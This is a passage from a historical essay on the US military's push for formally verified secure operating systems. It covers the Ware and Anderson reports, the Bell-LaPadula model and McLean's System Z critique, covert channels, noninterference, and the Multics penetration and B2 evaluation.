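# The Orange Book and the retreat from formally verified secure operating systems

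## Why the military wanted provably secure computers

The Orange Book, named for the colour of its cover, is the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which the US Department of Defense published in 1983 and made a standard in 1985. It graded the security of commercial computer systems, and the highest grade required a mathematical proof about the system's design. Few products reached the upper grades, and the industry settled on finding flaws and patching them. The criteria grew out of work that the US military, especially the Air Force, began in the late 1960s, when a change in how people used computers created a security problem that locks and guards could not solve.

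### Many users on one machine

Early large computers worked in batches. Users handed in punched cards or tape, the machine ran one job after another, and users came back later for the output. An agency with secrets could keep the whole machine in a locked vault and admit only people it had vetted, as Lipner recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

Time-sharing upset this arrangement. A time-sharing system gives each person at a terminal a brief turn on the processor and switches between them so fast that each seems to have the machine to themselves. By 1963 a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve 24 people at once, and programmers could correct their work in one sitting instead of waiting hours for a printout. But as MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) explain in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, different users' programs and data now sat in main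 memory at the same time. The users also worked out of sight of each other and of the machine's operators. The operating system, the software that shares out memory, processor time and files, kept one user's programs and data separate from another's.

In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer describes learning to program in 1965 at the System Development Corporation, a military contractor, on an experimental time-sharing machine with no access controls. He and some colleagues wanted more room for their own work, so they wrote a small program that took over the operating system, repacked the drums that stored other users' programs and altered the system's internal tables. It did this within a single turn of 300 milliseconds, and when it overran, the system crashed. The staff later added passwords and audit logs, but nothing in the hardware could stop a program from getting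 at the audit files. The crashes angered other users, and Schaefer recalls something close to a state of war between the users and the operating system's staff. As far as he knows, the culprits only wanted to get their work done faster, and nobody spied on or maliciously damaged anyone else's data.

The armed services had to guard against spies. They sort sensitive information into levels (Confidential, Secret, Top Secret) and give each person a clearance up to some level. Multilevel security means that one computer holds information at several levels while some of its users lack clearance for all of it. *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979) contrasts this with "dedicated mode", in which everyone who can reach the machine has clearance for everything on it. A fault in a dedicated computer therefore cannot reveal a secret to a user who lacks clearance for it. In multilevel mode, the computer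 itself has to keep users from seeing information above their clearance.

Lipner describes two pressing requirements of this kind that the Air Force had by the end of 1970. The Military Airlift Command carried passengers and cargo for all the services. Almost all of its traffic was unclassified, but a military contingency or special operation occasionally required the same aircraft and crews to fly a secret mission. The command wanted to handle both kinds of mission on the mainframes it was about to receive, and to let people without clearances use them too. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon had a narrower requirement. It wanted programmers with Secret clearances to build models on a time-sharing system, and analysts to run those models on Top Secret data.

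An installation could work around the problem by buying a separate computer for each level, running the levels at different hours and wiping the memory in between, or clearing every user to the highest level and having someone review the output by hand before releasing it lower down. Schell granted that these methods could be secure, but they were slow and expensive, and clearing more people raised the odds of clearing a traitor.

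### The Ware and Anderson reports

In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computing conference that an operating system must treat its users' programs as hostile. Some commercial machines prevented programs from overwriting each other's memory but let them read it freely, which gave no protection against espionage. Peters also wanted the critical code kept small so that some authority could examine and certify it.

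That October the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation. Its 1970 report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, is usually known as the Ware report. The task force concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, where cleared users worked at guarded terminals over protected lines, but not an open one, which had uncleared users and unprotected terminals and lines. It advised owners to keep classified material off open systems unless they could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure, though it thought one machine could safely alternate between open and closed operation. The task force also asked the Pentagon to lift its ban on using resource-sharing systems for classified work, because designers were still learning rapidly and needed practice.

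For the Airlift Command, this amounted to a refusal. Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a new doctorate from MIT, joined the service's Electronic Systems Division in 1971. He thought the Ware panel had listed the problems but offered almost no solutions. In 1972 he commissioned a second study, from a panel organised by James P. Anderson, a consultant who had served on Ware's task force.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, treated the malicious user as the central problem. Such a user has a legitimate account and writes programs to subvert the operating system from within, so fences and encrypted lines offer no protection. Manufacturers had assumed a friendly setting in which violations were accidental, and had designed their controls accordingly. Anderson's panel saw little chance of adding real security after a system was built.

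The panel estimated that the Air Force wasted about $100 million a year because it lacked multilevel systems. The Air Force spent some $347 million a year on the relevant staff, equipment and physical protection, and the panel judged that measures such as duplicate machines, night-time scheduling and extra clearances raised the cost of an average system by about 40 percent. Without that mark-up, the $347 million would have been about $248 million, a saving of $99 million. (A footnote describes the 40 percent as a share of total cost, which would give a saving of $139 million.) The panel's range for individual systems ran from 10 percent to over 100 percent, so the $100 million estimate is best taken as an order of magnitude.

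The panel compared it with the cost of a development programme, $8 million over six years. That covered only the main work, from a mathematical model of security to a working prototype. Secure terminals, encryption equipment, interim repairs and longer-range research were budgeted separately and brought the whole plan to nearly $30 million. Even at that price, the plan looked like good value on paper. Lipner, who sat on the panel, observes that, surprisingly, its report does not discuss the commercial computer industry. The panel assumed that the government would finish the research, publish its requirements and find suppliers ready to build to them.

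### The case against penetrate and patch

The obvious alternative to a provably secure system was "penetrate and patch", which meant hiring a "tiger team" to break into a system, fixing the flaws it found, and repeating the process. Schell had served on such teams, and by his account each found serious weaknesses within hours or days. One team tested an IBM machine that held confidential material on the choice of Air Force contractors. When the team requested the password file by name, the machine printed the passwords of all the time-sharing users.

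Repairs did not help much. Anderson reports that after a successful break-in to one large system, its owner and manufacturer made more than 250 changes to the operating system, which took 10 to 15 person-years including testing. The next attack succeeded in less than one person-week. Schell explains that security holes come from oversights in a hard design problem, seldom from stupidity, and that whoever writes the fix faces the same problem. When Honeywell corrected all the implementation flaws that his team had reported in its Multics operating system, the team got in again through a flaw that the corrections had created. The designer also has to find every hole, because an attacker needs only one and new attackers tend to find holes that earlier ones missed. A spy can rehearse an attack on another copy of the machine.

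Anderson's panel estimated what each approach would cost the defender and the attacker.

| Approach | Cost to the defender, per system | Cost to a malicious user of breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign and rewrite | $10 million | "blocked" |

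The last entry was a forecast, since nobody had yet built such a system.

Schell worried more about a tiger team failing to break into a system. A failed attack might mean that the system was secure, or only that the attackers lacked skill or imagination. Anderson's panel held that the system's security is unknown after such a failure. Trying every possible program would settle the question, but Schell reckoned that the sun would burn out before this could be done. He compared the problem to Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, which its users kept trusting because they had no confirmation that the British were reading their messages.

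Schell was an advocate, and he picked his cases from exercises he had taken part in. But the panel knew of no tiger team that had failed to break in, and Ware later compared the operating systems of the 1960s to Swiss cheese. Schell's argument is very strong against relying on testing for certainty, but weaker as evidence that another method can provide it or that everyone needs it. Forcing an attacker to spend $8,000 instead of $3,000 is no defence against a foreign intelligence service, but a business worried about thieves can also call the police. Schell recognised this difference, writing that the military "cannot sue the KGB", and took it as a reason not to wait for industry to solve the problem unprompted.

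### The reference monitor and the security kernel

If nobody could check a whole operating system, perhaps the part that mattered for security could be made small enough to check. Anderson's panel built its programme on this idea, which it called the reference monitor: a mechanism that compares every attempt by a user or program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

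- nobody can tamper with it;
- every access goes through it, without exception;
- it is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

The panel illustrated these requirements by applying them to GCOS, the operating system of a Honeywell machine then in military use. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call on GCOS, and most of GCOS ran with that confinement switched off, so some accesses escaped the check. GCOS as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because GCOS and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and tiger teams had already shown that it could not protect itself.

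A security kernel is an implementation of a reference monitor. Anderson used the term for the software alone, while Schell's more useful 1979 definition also includes the associated hardware. Schell pictured ten to twenty small routines with sole control of the hardware that stores information. Every other program, including the rest of the operating system, would have to request access from the kernel. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. It includes the kernel and any program outside it that needs special privileges, such as the one that backs up all users' files.

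The kernel also has to enforce access rules that users cannot change. Under discretionary access control, users decide who may see their own files, whereas under mandatory access control, the system decides from the file's label and the user's clearance. The difference matters because of the Trojan horse, a program that does its advertised job while secretly violating security. Daniel Edwards of the National Security Agency introduced the term while serving on Anderson's panel. Schell's team made a Trojan horse from a program meant to keep classified and unclassified work apart. The altered program hid a copy of each classified job, which an unclassified job later collected. Discretionary rules are weak against such programs because a program normally has the permissions of whoever runs it and can give away whatever that person could. Mandatory rules restrict the program as well as the user.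 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the MITRE Corporation, turned such rules into a mathematical model in the years after 1972.

Computer security specialists distinguish features from assurance. Features are the protections a system has, such as passwords, labels and audit logs. Assurance is the evidence that those protections work as their makers claim. GCOS had passwords, but it left copies of them in memory where a user could print them. The military later chose GCOS for a major command system under a contract that required multilevel security, and the evaluators found flaws so deep that they judged the machine impossible to secure.

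### Proof, and what it promised

The strongest assurance on offer was formal verification: a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do, known as its specification. Suppose that a system merges two files and must label the result. Number the levels from 0 for unclassified to 3 for Top Secret, and call the labels of the two files *a* and *b*. The specification is that the new label must be at least as high as *a*, at least as high as *b*, and equal to one of them. Here is a program:

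```
merge_label(a, b):
    if a >= b then return a
    else return b
```

The proof has two cases. If *a* is at least *b*, the program returns *a*, which is at least as high as both labels. Otherwise *b* is greater than *a*, the program returns *b*, and the same reasoning applies. These cases cover every pair of labels, so the program always meets its specification. With four levels, a tester could try all sixteen pairs. An operating system has too many possible states to test each one, but a proof can cover them all.

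The proof doesn't show that the specification was the right one. Ware's task force had noticed that a figure for a weapon's range can be more sensitive than the data used to calculate it. In that case the correct label for the result is higher than either *a* or *b*, and the program above is wrong even though it provably meets its specification.

Program proof was an active research topic by 1972, and Anderson's panel counted on it to link the security model to the code. Researchers would first prove that a design satisfied the model (a design proof) and then that the code satisfied the design (a code proof). If both proofs succeeded, the panel expected that a single machine could hold data of any classification and serve people of any clearance, and that it could even run system software written by strangers with no risk that a trap door, a hidden way round the checks, would release a secret.

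By 1979 the Air Force had ended its programme, with $8 million of work done and, on Schell's figures, about $10 million to go. Some of its senior officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, continued to fund at least four secure operating systems, most of them built around kernels. Confidence in kernels was high. Schell wrote that year that theorems now showed a kernel to be safe whatever program ran on top of it, provided that the kernel followed its model exactly. An evaluator could therefore check the kernel against the model instead of thinking up attacks and trying them. Schell claimed that such a design would withstand even "all those clever attacks that the kernel designers never contemplated".

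## Defining security mathematically, and what the definition left out

Schell's confidence that a kernel would withstand attacks nobody had thought of depended on a precise statement of what the kernel had to prevent. Ware's task force had formalised the obvious rule that nobody may read above their clearance, though Anderson's panel objected that this was necessary for security but not sufficient. Between 1972 and 1976 the Air Force paid for two attempts at a fuller definition, one at Case Western Reserve University and the other by Bell and LaPadula at MITRE. The MITRE version became the standard. Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) started from a general description of a computer system, based partly on ideas from systems theory, which they refined in further reports.

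### The Bell-LaPadula model

The model divides a computer into subjects and objects. Subjects are users and the programs that act for them. Objects, such as files, hold information. Each subject has a clearance and each object has a classification. Both are labels that combine a level, such as Secret, with a set of categories, such as nuclear weapons. One label *dominates* another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. Some labels cannot be ranked against each other. For example, neither Top Secret without the nuclear weapons category nor Secret with it dominates the other.

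A state of the system is a snapshot. It records which subjects have which objects open, everyone's labels, and a table of discretionary permissions. A subject can open an object to read it, to append to it without seeing its contents, or to write, which in this model means both seeing and altering. Each subject also has a current level, which its clearance must dominate. A state is secure if it meets three conditions:

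- The *simple security property*, or "no read up": if a subject has an object open for reading or writing, the subject's clearance dominates the object's classification.
- The *\*-property* (pronounced "star property"), or "no write down": a subject's current level dominates the classification of anything it is reading, and the classification of anything it is appending to dominates its current level. For writing, the two must be equal.
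- The *discretionary security property*: the table of permissions allows every access that is currently open.

The first condition copies the rule for paper documents. The second had no explicit counterpart on paper, because the services trusted a cleared officer not to copy a secret into an unclassified memo. They could not trust a program the same way. For example, a captain with a Secret clearance might use a text editor written by an uncleared spy who hid extra instructions in it.

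1. The spy creates an unclassified file called *drop* and sets its permissions so that the captain's programs may append to it.
2. The captain runs the editor at a current level of Secret and opens *plan*, a Secret file. Her clearance dominates its classification, so the kernel lets the editor read it.
3. The hidden instructions ask to append to *drop*. The permissions allow this, and so does the simple security property, which does not restrict appending. If these were the only rules, the editor would copy *plan* into *drop* for the spy to read later.
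4. Under the \*-property, the kernel also checks that the classification of *drop* dominates the editor's current level. Unclassified does not dominate Secret, so the kernel refuses.
5. The editor could try the reverse order, opening *drop* at a current level of Unclassified and then asking for *plan*. To hold both files open, it would need a current level of at least Secret and also no higher than Unclassified. No such level exists, so the kernel refuses again.

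The kernel does not have to recognise the editor as malicious, which is why the rule looked so powerful.

Bell and LaPadula then had to show that a running system would stay secure. As a system grants or refuses requests, it moves through a sequence of states *z*₀, *z*₁, *z*₂, and so on. Their Basic Security Theorem gives the requirements for every state to be secure. The first state must be secure. Each transition must add no access that breaks the three conditions under the new labels and permissions, and must remove any existing access that would now break them.

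The proof is by induction. *z*₀ is secure by assumption. If *z*ₙ is secure, *z*ₙ₊₁ could be insecure only if the transition opened an improper access or kept one that had become improper. The conditions exclude both, so every state the system reaches is secure. A designer could therefore check each kind of transition once, without checking the endless sequences in which an attacker might combine them. Bell and LaPadula thought this made security much simpler to maintain than other properties of comparable difficulty.

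The model covered the disclosure of information but not its corruption, which worried banks more. Its label rules allowed an unclassified program to append rubbish to a Top Secret file.

### Programs that have to break the rules

MITRE built a prototype kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer and found the \*-property too simple for a working system. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of a print spooler, the program that queues documents for the printers. The spooler has to run at Top Secret to read Top Secret files, but the \*-property then forbids it to put anything in the Secret, Confidential or Unclassified queues. The designer has to exempt the spooler from the rule unless each level has its own printing path.

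Bell and LaPadula allowed such exemptions and called the exempt programs trusted subjects. But permission to write down is what a Trojan horse needs, so someone had to prove that the spooler never mixes information from different levels, even when an attacker feeds it hostile input. The proof about the kernel does not help, because the model only exempts trusted subjects from the \*-property and gives no rule for what they must do instead. Each trusted subject needs its own specification and proof, as does every other privileged program in the trusted computing base.

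People also have to write down. The Military Message Experiment, which tried out email in a military command in the late 1970s, showed that the model was nearly unusable for that purpose. An officer reading a Secret message at a current level of Secret cannot send an unclassified reply, even one that only confirms a time. She also cannot copy an unclassified paragraph out of the message, because the model gives the whole message a single label. In an office with paper files, she would do both routinely, and the service would rely on her judgement.

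### Covert channels

A Trojan horse can also leak a secret without writing it anywhere. Suppose it runs at Secret and an accomplice program runs at Unclassified. Both can read a certain unclassified file, and the accomplice can also write to it. Like most systems that serve several users, the system blocks writing to a file while another program is reading it. The two programs follow a fixed schedule, say one signal per second. To send a 1, the Trojan horse opens the file for reading, and to send a 0 it leaves the file alone. Each second the accomplice tries to write to the file, and interprets a refusal as 1 and success as 0.

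Each access in this exchange obeys the model. A Secret program may read an unclassified file, and an unclassified program may write to it. The information travels through the lock, which the designers did not label as an object because they never thought of it as a place to store information. Butler Lampson of Xerox brought the term "covert channel" into the open literature in 1973 for such paths. The lock is a storage channel. In a timing channel, the Trojan horse affects how long something takes, such as by keeping the processor busy until an agreed moment on the system clock. Other users' activity makes these signals noisy, so the sender may have to repeat them or use error-correcting codes.

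How much a covert channel matters depends on its speed. A one-megabyte file contains 8 million bits, which would take about 22 hours to leak at 100 bits per second and about 93 days at 1 bit per second. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Orange Book, classed anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals ran at about that speed and a system that leaked data as fast as a terminal's normal output could hardly be called secure. It accepted channels below 1 bit per second in most settings. For channels between those rates, it acknowledged that removing every one might slow some systems too much, and it recommended auditing instead. Where possible, the system was to be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds, a rate at which the same file would take about two and a half years to leak.

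These limits make sense for large files, but some secrets are short. The US government's standard cipher of the time had a 56-bit key, which would leak in under a minute through a channel of 1 bit per second, and an attacker who has the key may not need to steal the files.

Designers could close some channels by giving each level its own apparent copy of a shared resource, but this often slowed the machine badly for legitimate users. The team that built a kernel for IBM's System/370 computers concluded that it could at best reduce covert channels to "acceptable bandwidths". This was a large retreat from the early 1970s promise that no secret would escape. A proof could still establish that no program would break the access rules, but designers now claimed only to limit how fast secrets could escape, which depended on measuring the rate and judging whether it was tolerable.

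### What the undecidability theorem rules out

In 1976 Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman published a mathematical result, in *Protection in Operating Systems*, that seemed to threaten the whole programme. They studied systems that keep permissions in a table, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or removes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. The "safety" question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can give a subject a particular right to an object that it should not have. They proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every set of commands and every starting table.

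The proof makes the table behave like a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Rights in the table stand for the symbols on the machine's tape, commands imitate its steps, and creating a new subject adds more tape. The commands release a particular right only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that always decided safety would therefore decide whether any given Turing machine halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

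The theorem means that nobody can build a checker that takes any protection system and always returns the right verdict. It doesn't rule out proving a particular system safe, algorithms that work for a restricted family of systems, or checkers that sometimes give up without an answer. Harrison and colleagues showed that the question is decidable in restricted cases, including systems whose commands each make only a single change to the table. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof about that case and another elsewhere in the original paper, but the main theorem survives both. According to Bishop's textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described, in the same year as the original paper, a system whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size.

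Pittelli (1987) showed in *The Bell-LaPadula Computer Security Model Represented as a Special Case* that the Bell-LaPadula model is a special case of this table model. If the labels never change, the induction immediately shows that an uncleared subject can never open a Secret file for reading. This is a reason for designers to choose access rules that permit a proof, because an arbitrary set of rules may not have one that anybody can find.

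MacKenzie and Pottinger connect the theorem with covert channels, but the theorem concerns rights that a system records in its table. A program that signals through a file lock acquires no new right, so even a perfect answer to the safety question would not reveal the channel.

### System Z

The most damaging criticism of the model came from John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory. He first questioned the Basic Security Theorem, which advocates had cited as a reason to trust systems built on the model. When Schaefer heard McLean's doubts, he made up a rule that was roughly the reverse of the \*-property and challenged McLean to prove the theorem for it. Under the reversed rule, a subject may write only to objects at or below its own level, so a program can copy secrets into unclassified files.

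McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985) gives the proof, and the induction works exactly as before. It would work for any definition of a secure state, because it shows only the tautology that a system which never enters a forbidden state is never in one. McLean also pointed out that the theorem as published was strictly false, since under Bell and LaPadula's definition a system could start in an insecure state and still count as secure. Bell later called this error real but not devastating. McLean added that Bell and LaPadula do not seem to have offered the theorem as evidence that their definition was a good one, although others had used it that way.

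A year later McLean circulated a design that fully met the original definition. *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) describes this "System Z", which starts in a secure state and has only one kind of transition. When a subject requests any kind of access to an object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the table and grants the request. Every state is secure by the Bell-LaPadula definition, even though anybody can read anything, because nobody can read up or write down once everything is unclassified.

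The definition examines one state at a time, so it misses harm caused by the transition between states. McLean raised a similar problem about a program that reads a Secret file, closes it, lowers its current level and then writes to an unclassified file. Each state counts as secure because the program never has both files open at once, yet a program that retains what it read can leak the secret. The \*-property would be stricter than necessary if programs had no memory.

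McLean read the 1983 Orange Book as all but requiring a model of this type for formal verification of a design. The book also stated that the \*-property was enough to stop Trojan horses from compromising information. System Z is a counterexample to that statement.

Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replied that McLean had confused two meanings of the word "security". In the model, Bell said, the term covered three desirable properties, and nobody had claimed that these captured everything people mean by it. He compared the model to Newton's theory of gravitation, which nobody faults for leaving out nuclear forces. He added that anyone who disliked System Z could add a rule of "tranquility", which forbids changes to labels or allows only authorised subjects to make them. His first report with LaPadula had contained such a rule. McLean had already answered that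 the 1976 report, the one people cited, did not mention tranquility and included an operation that violated it. Engineers did adopt the rule. *Multics Design Document MDD-002* lists tranquility as an axiom of the model, with an exception for privileged changes.

Bell also argued that a design might need System Z's transition. He imagined a portable computer for forward observers, soldiers who work close to the enemy. If capture is imminent, the computer overwrites all its files and then relabels them as unclassified. Bell notes that the model represents only the relabelling, not the overwriting. The model therefore does not distinguish between a computer that wipes its files before relabelling them and one that relabels them intact.

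Bell was right that a model can be useful without being complete, and that a modeller who found this transition in a design would ask the designer about it. He also objected that McLean could not condemn every definition based on secure states from one example, but the example generalises. If a definition accepts one state in which a file is Secret and another in which the same file, with the same contents, is Unclassified, it must also accept a jump from one to the other, unless the state records its own history. McLean had the better argument on this point. An evaluator who checks a kernel against the model, as Schell had proposed in 1979, can establish that the kernel obeys the model's rules but must still judge whether those rules are the right ones.

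McLean tried to repair the definition by restricting transitions as well as states, for example by forbidding a system to change labels and grant access in the same step. He was dissatisfied because the result still let labels change too freely. He came to doubt that one definition could suit every system and suggested defining security separately for each application. He, Carl Landwehr and Constance Heitmeyer had already done this for military messages in 1984, in a model that gave people roles, such as one with the authority to downgrade a document.

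### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI International, a research institute in California, defined security using only what users type and what they see, rather than files, labels or open accesses. Under their definition, called noninterference, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

To make this exact, let *w* be any sequence of commands from all the users of a system, and let *purge*(*w*) be the same sequence after deleting every command from a group *G*. Write *out*(*u*, *w*) for what user *u* sees after the system has carried out *w*. Then *G* does not interfere with *u* if, for every possible sequence *w*,

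*out*(*u*, *w*) = *out*(*u*, *purge*(*w*)).

In a multilevel system, *G* consists of all users whose level is not dominated by *u*'s clearance. The system must look the same to *u* as if those users had never used it.

System Z fails this test. If a cleared user stores a secret in a file and an uncleared user then asks to read it, System Z relabels everything and displays the secret. If the cleared user's commands are deleted, the uncleared user sees something else. The file lock also fails, because the accomplice's attempt to write is refused when the Trojan horse is reading but succeeds when the Trojan horse's commands are deleted. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, the search for covert channels was a separate step after the proof. Noninterference makes it part of the proof, at least for channels that the mathematical description of the system includes. If the description omits the time at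 which outputs appear, the proof can still miss a timing channel.

Millen (1987) explains that under definitions of this type, information has flowed if one user can deduce anything about another's inputs from the outputs he receives. Earlier methods traced flows between individual variables or registers. They were good at finding covert channels, but they also reported flows that did not exist.

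Noninterference is a rigid definition. The Orange Book could tolerate a channel of less than 1 bit per second, but under noninterference a single bit per year is a violation. If the behaviour of a shared resource, such as a lock, disk or printer queue, depends on what cleared users do, designers have to divide the resource up or describe it in a way that hides the dependence. Noninterference also forbids deliberate release, because an officer who declassifies a report changes what uncleared people can see, as does Bell's forward observer if he triggers the emergency relabelling. A practical system therefore needs exceptions, and each exception needs its own justification, just as trusted subjects did. Critics quoted by MacKenzie and Pottinger complained that the approach "exacerbated the conflict between security and functionality".

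Honeywell was the first to apply noninterference to a real system, in a project called LOCK that put the reference monitor in separate hardware. Decades later, the information-flow proof for the seL4 kernel established a property of the same family.

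## Multics, security kernels and the size of the trusted computing base

Anderson's panel wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely. A good security model is little help if the code that implements it is too large to check. In the mid-1970s the Air Force used Multics to try to find out how little trusted code a full commercial operating system needed. MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs had begun Multics in the mid-1960s, and Honeywell sold it from the early 1970s.

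### How Multics protected itself

The designers planned Multics as a "computer utility", one large machine serving many customers who might have conflicting interests, so they built in protection from the start. But the system did not guard against "sustained and intelligently conceived espionage", according to a 1965 design paper quoted in *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history by former Multics developer Van Vleck.

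Multics kept all information in segments, which were blocks of memory, each with its own size and access permissions. *The Multics Virtual Memory* explains that programs addressed segments directly, wherever the system physically stored them, instead of copying data in and out of files. This let the processor check each access, whereas a program on GCOS reached its files through an operating system that ran mostly unchecked. Each segment had an access control list, which named the users who could use it and what each could do. Saltzer's 1974 paper *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* describes these lists and ends with several weaknesses that the designers already knew about.

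A second mechanism protected the operating system from its users. Schroeder and Saltzer describe concentric rings of decreasing privilege in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings*. The core of the operating system ran in ring 0, the innermost, and users' programs ran further out. A program could call a routine in an inner ring only at approved entry points. On the first Multics machine, the GE 645, software did much of this checking. Its successor, the Honeywell 6180, did it in hardware.

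Multics also suffered very little from buffer overflows, which became one of the commonest ways to break into computers. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into an area of memory than the area can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever comes next. An attacker can use this to replace the address of the next instruction and make the processor run code of his own. Karger and Schell, in *Thirty Years Later*, their 2002 retrospective, found essentially no such flaws in the published history of Multics and gave two reasons:

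- Most of Multics was in the programming language PL/I, which requires a maximum length for every string of characters. If a string is too long, the compiled program cuts it off. In C, the language of Unix and Linux, a string simply continues until the next zero byte.
- The hardware refused to execute data as instructions, and it stopped any program that ran off the end of a segment. The stack, the area that holds return addresses, grew in the direction that made an overflow spill into unused space.

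### The 1974 attack

The Air Force offered to pay Honeywell to improve Multics security for its Data Services Center in the Pentagon, but Honeywell declined because it considered the system secure enough. Schell and Lieutenant Paul Karger set out to show that it was not. Both had worked on Multics at MIT but left months earlier. They bought ordinary computer time on MIT's GE 645 and on a Honeywell machine in Phoenix, and used no privileged accounts on either. Any user at MIT could read the source code. They debugged their attacks on the Air Force's own Multics in Rome, New York, before trying them on MIT's.

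The attackers found flaws in both the hardware and the software. One involved arguments, the values and addresses that a program passes to a routine it calls. Code in ring 0 can write almost anywhere. If a user passes it the address of a protected location and it fails to check, it will make a change that the user could not make directly. According to Multicians, a website on the system's history, an obsolete entry point left over from a student's thesis mishandled its arguments. The routine no longer did anything, but it still ran in ring 0. The attackers used it to make the supervisor alter its own code, and then installed a permanent tool that could read any file and change any location in memory.

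The attackers took the password file, and at a meeting they handed the programmer who had written the login software his own password on a slip of paper. He had scrambled the stored passwords by squaring each one and discarding some of the digits, which left only a few hundred possibilities to try. Multics recorded when each file was last modified, and the attackers erased that evidence too.

Karger and Schell also wanted to know whether a spy could plant a trap door in the manufacturer's own copy of the software. They put one into the development system for the new 6180, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. They had made it harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it work. Their report hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when General Motors noticed an odd error message while auditing its own Multics. (Multicians states that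 nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180, but Karger and Schell planted this one, so their account is more credible.) The report also suggested hiding a trap door in the compiler.

"Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis" (June 1974) concluded that Multics was significantly better designed than other systems of its time but could not be certified as secure. The paper judged Multics adequate for the Data Services Center, where all users had at least a Secret clearance. For an open system with uncleared users, it concluded that "restructuring is essential" and that the new structure had to centre on a verifiable security kernel.

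Honeywell added mandatory access controls to Multics and shipped them to every customer, with all data and users set to the lowest level unless the customer chose otherwise. Karger and Schell considered this an important decision, because anyone who wrote an application for Multics had to make sure it worked with the controls. Other manufacturers sold such controls as an option, and many application developers never knew they existed.

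### Project Guardian and the B2 rating

The restructuring began in 1975 as Project Guardian, which Honeywell, MIT, MITRE and the Air Force ran together. According to Van Vleck, ring 0 contained about 44,000 lines of code in 1974, and trusted programs outside it contained another 10,000. Much of this code had nothing to do with security. The designers had put the dynamic linker, which connects a running program to the routines it calls, in ring 0 for speed, although ring 0 never used it.

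So much code was hard to get right. In 1973–74, researchers at MIT searched the supervisor for one type of mistake, in which privileged code checks a value in the user's memory and then reads it again to use it. The user can change the value between the two reads. The researchers found at least eight cases that an attacker could exploit. The fix was easy, because ring 0 only had to copy the value before checking it.

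In *Engineering a security kernel for Multics*, Schroeder wrote that the researchers hoped to identify the minimum mechanism that had to be correct, simplify it until people could check it by reading it, and build it to show that the smaller kernel could still do everything Multics did at an acceptable speed. This was a more modest aim than mathematical proof. The MIT team built prototypes that moved various functions out of ring 0, and Van Vleck reports that these looked likely to halve the kernel but would noticeably slow the system. In *The Multics kernel design project*, Schroeder found the effects on size and speed encouraging and concluded that verifiable kernels "may someday be feasible".

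In August 1976 the Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to the service's computer security work, including the Multics kernel. Van Vleck traces the order to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Karger and Schell maintain that the work was cheap, successful and popular with users in all three services, though Schell had started it and was not neutral. Schroeder, Clark and colleagues described MIT's part in June 1977 in *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project*. The prototypes never became part of the product, because nobody had the money to solve their performance problems.

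Multics went to its Orange Book evaluation with a large ring 0. The people who wrote the criteria had modeled class B2 on Multics with its new access controls, so they expected it to pass. It could not have reached B3 without the restructuring planned under Project Guardian. Formal evaluation began in December 1982, and the evaluators spent February to July 1984 trying to break in.

Olin Sibert, a Multics expert on the evaluation team, was confident that the team would find nothing serious. After the first day's discussion, he wrote a successful attack that evening. The team eventually found five flaws that each gave an attacker complete control. The official report counted 70 confirmed flaws, a quarter of them exploitable. None was a design error, and most were simple programming mistakes. One engineer also found a covert channel that could carry Top Secret data to an unclassified user at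 up to 110 baud, or roughly 110 bits per second, slightly above the rate the Orange Book classed as high. Honeywell fixed the flaws that mattered, and Multics received its B2 rating in September 1985. Nine months later Bull, which had taken over the product, cancelled it.

After a decade of scrutiny by security specialists, the privileged code still contained five ways for an attacker to take over the machine through programming errors. None involved a design error, which Sibert took as a vindication of the architecture. This is evidence in favor of rings and segments, but programming errors are just as useful to an attacker.

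Shapiro (2004), in *Extracting the Lessons of Multics*, attributes the system's commercial failure mainly to cheap minicomputers and microprocessors. Multics could not move to the new hardware because it depended on segments and rings, which other manufacturers did not adopt. Shapiro adds that Multics never needed these features, because later systems became just as secure with only two levels of privilege and ordinary memory protection. One of his main examples, the Gemini kernel, is a poor one because Karger and Schell name it as one of the few systems that used the segments in Intel's processors. The other, KeyKOS, fits better. It replaced many small protected areas of memory with many small protected programs, as later small kernels also did.

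### How much code has to be trusted

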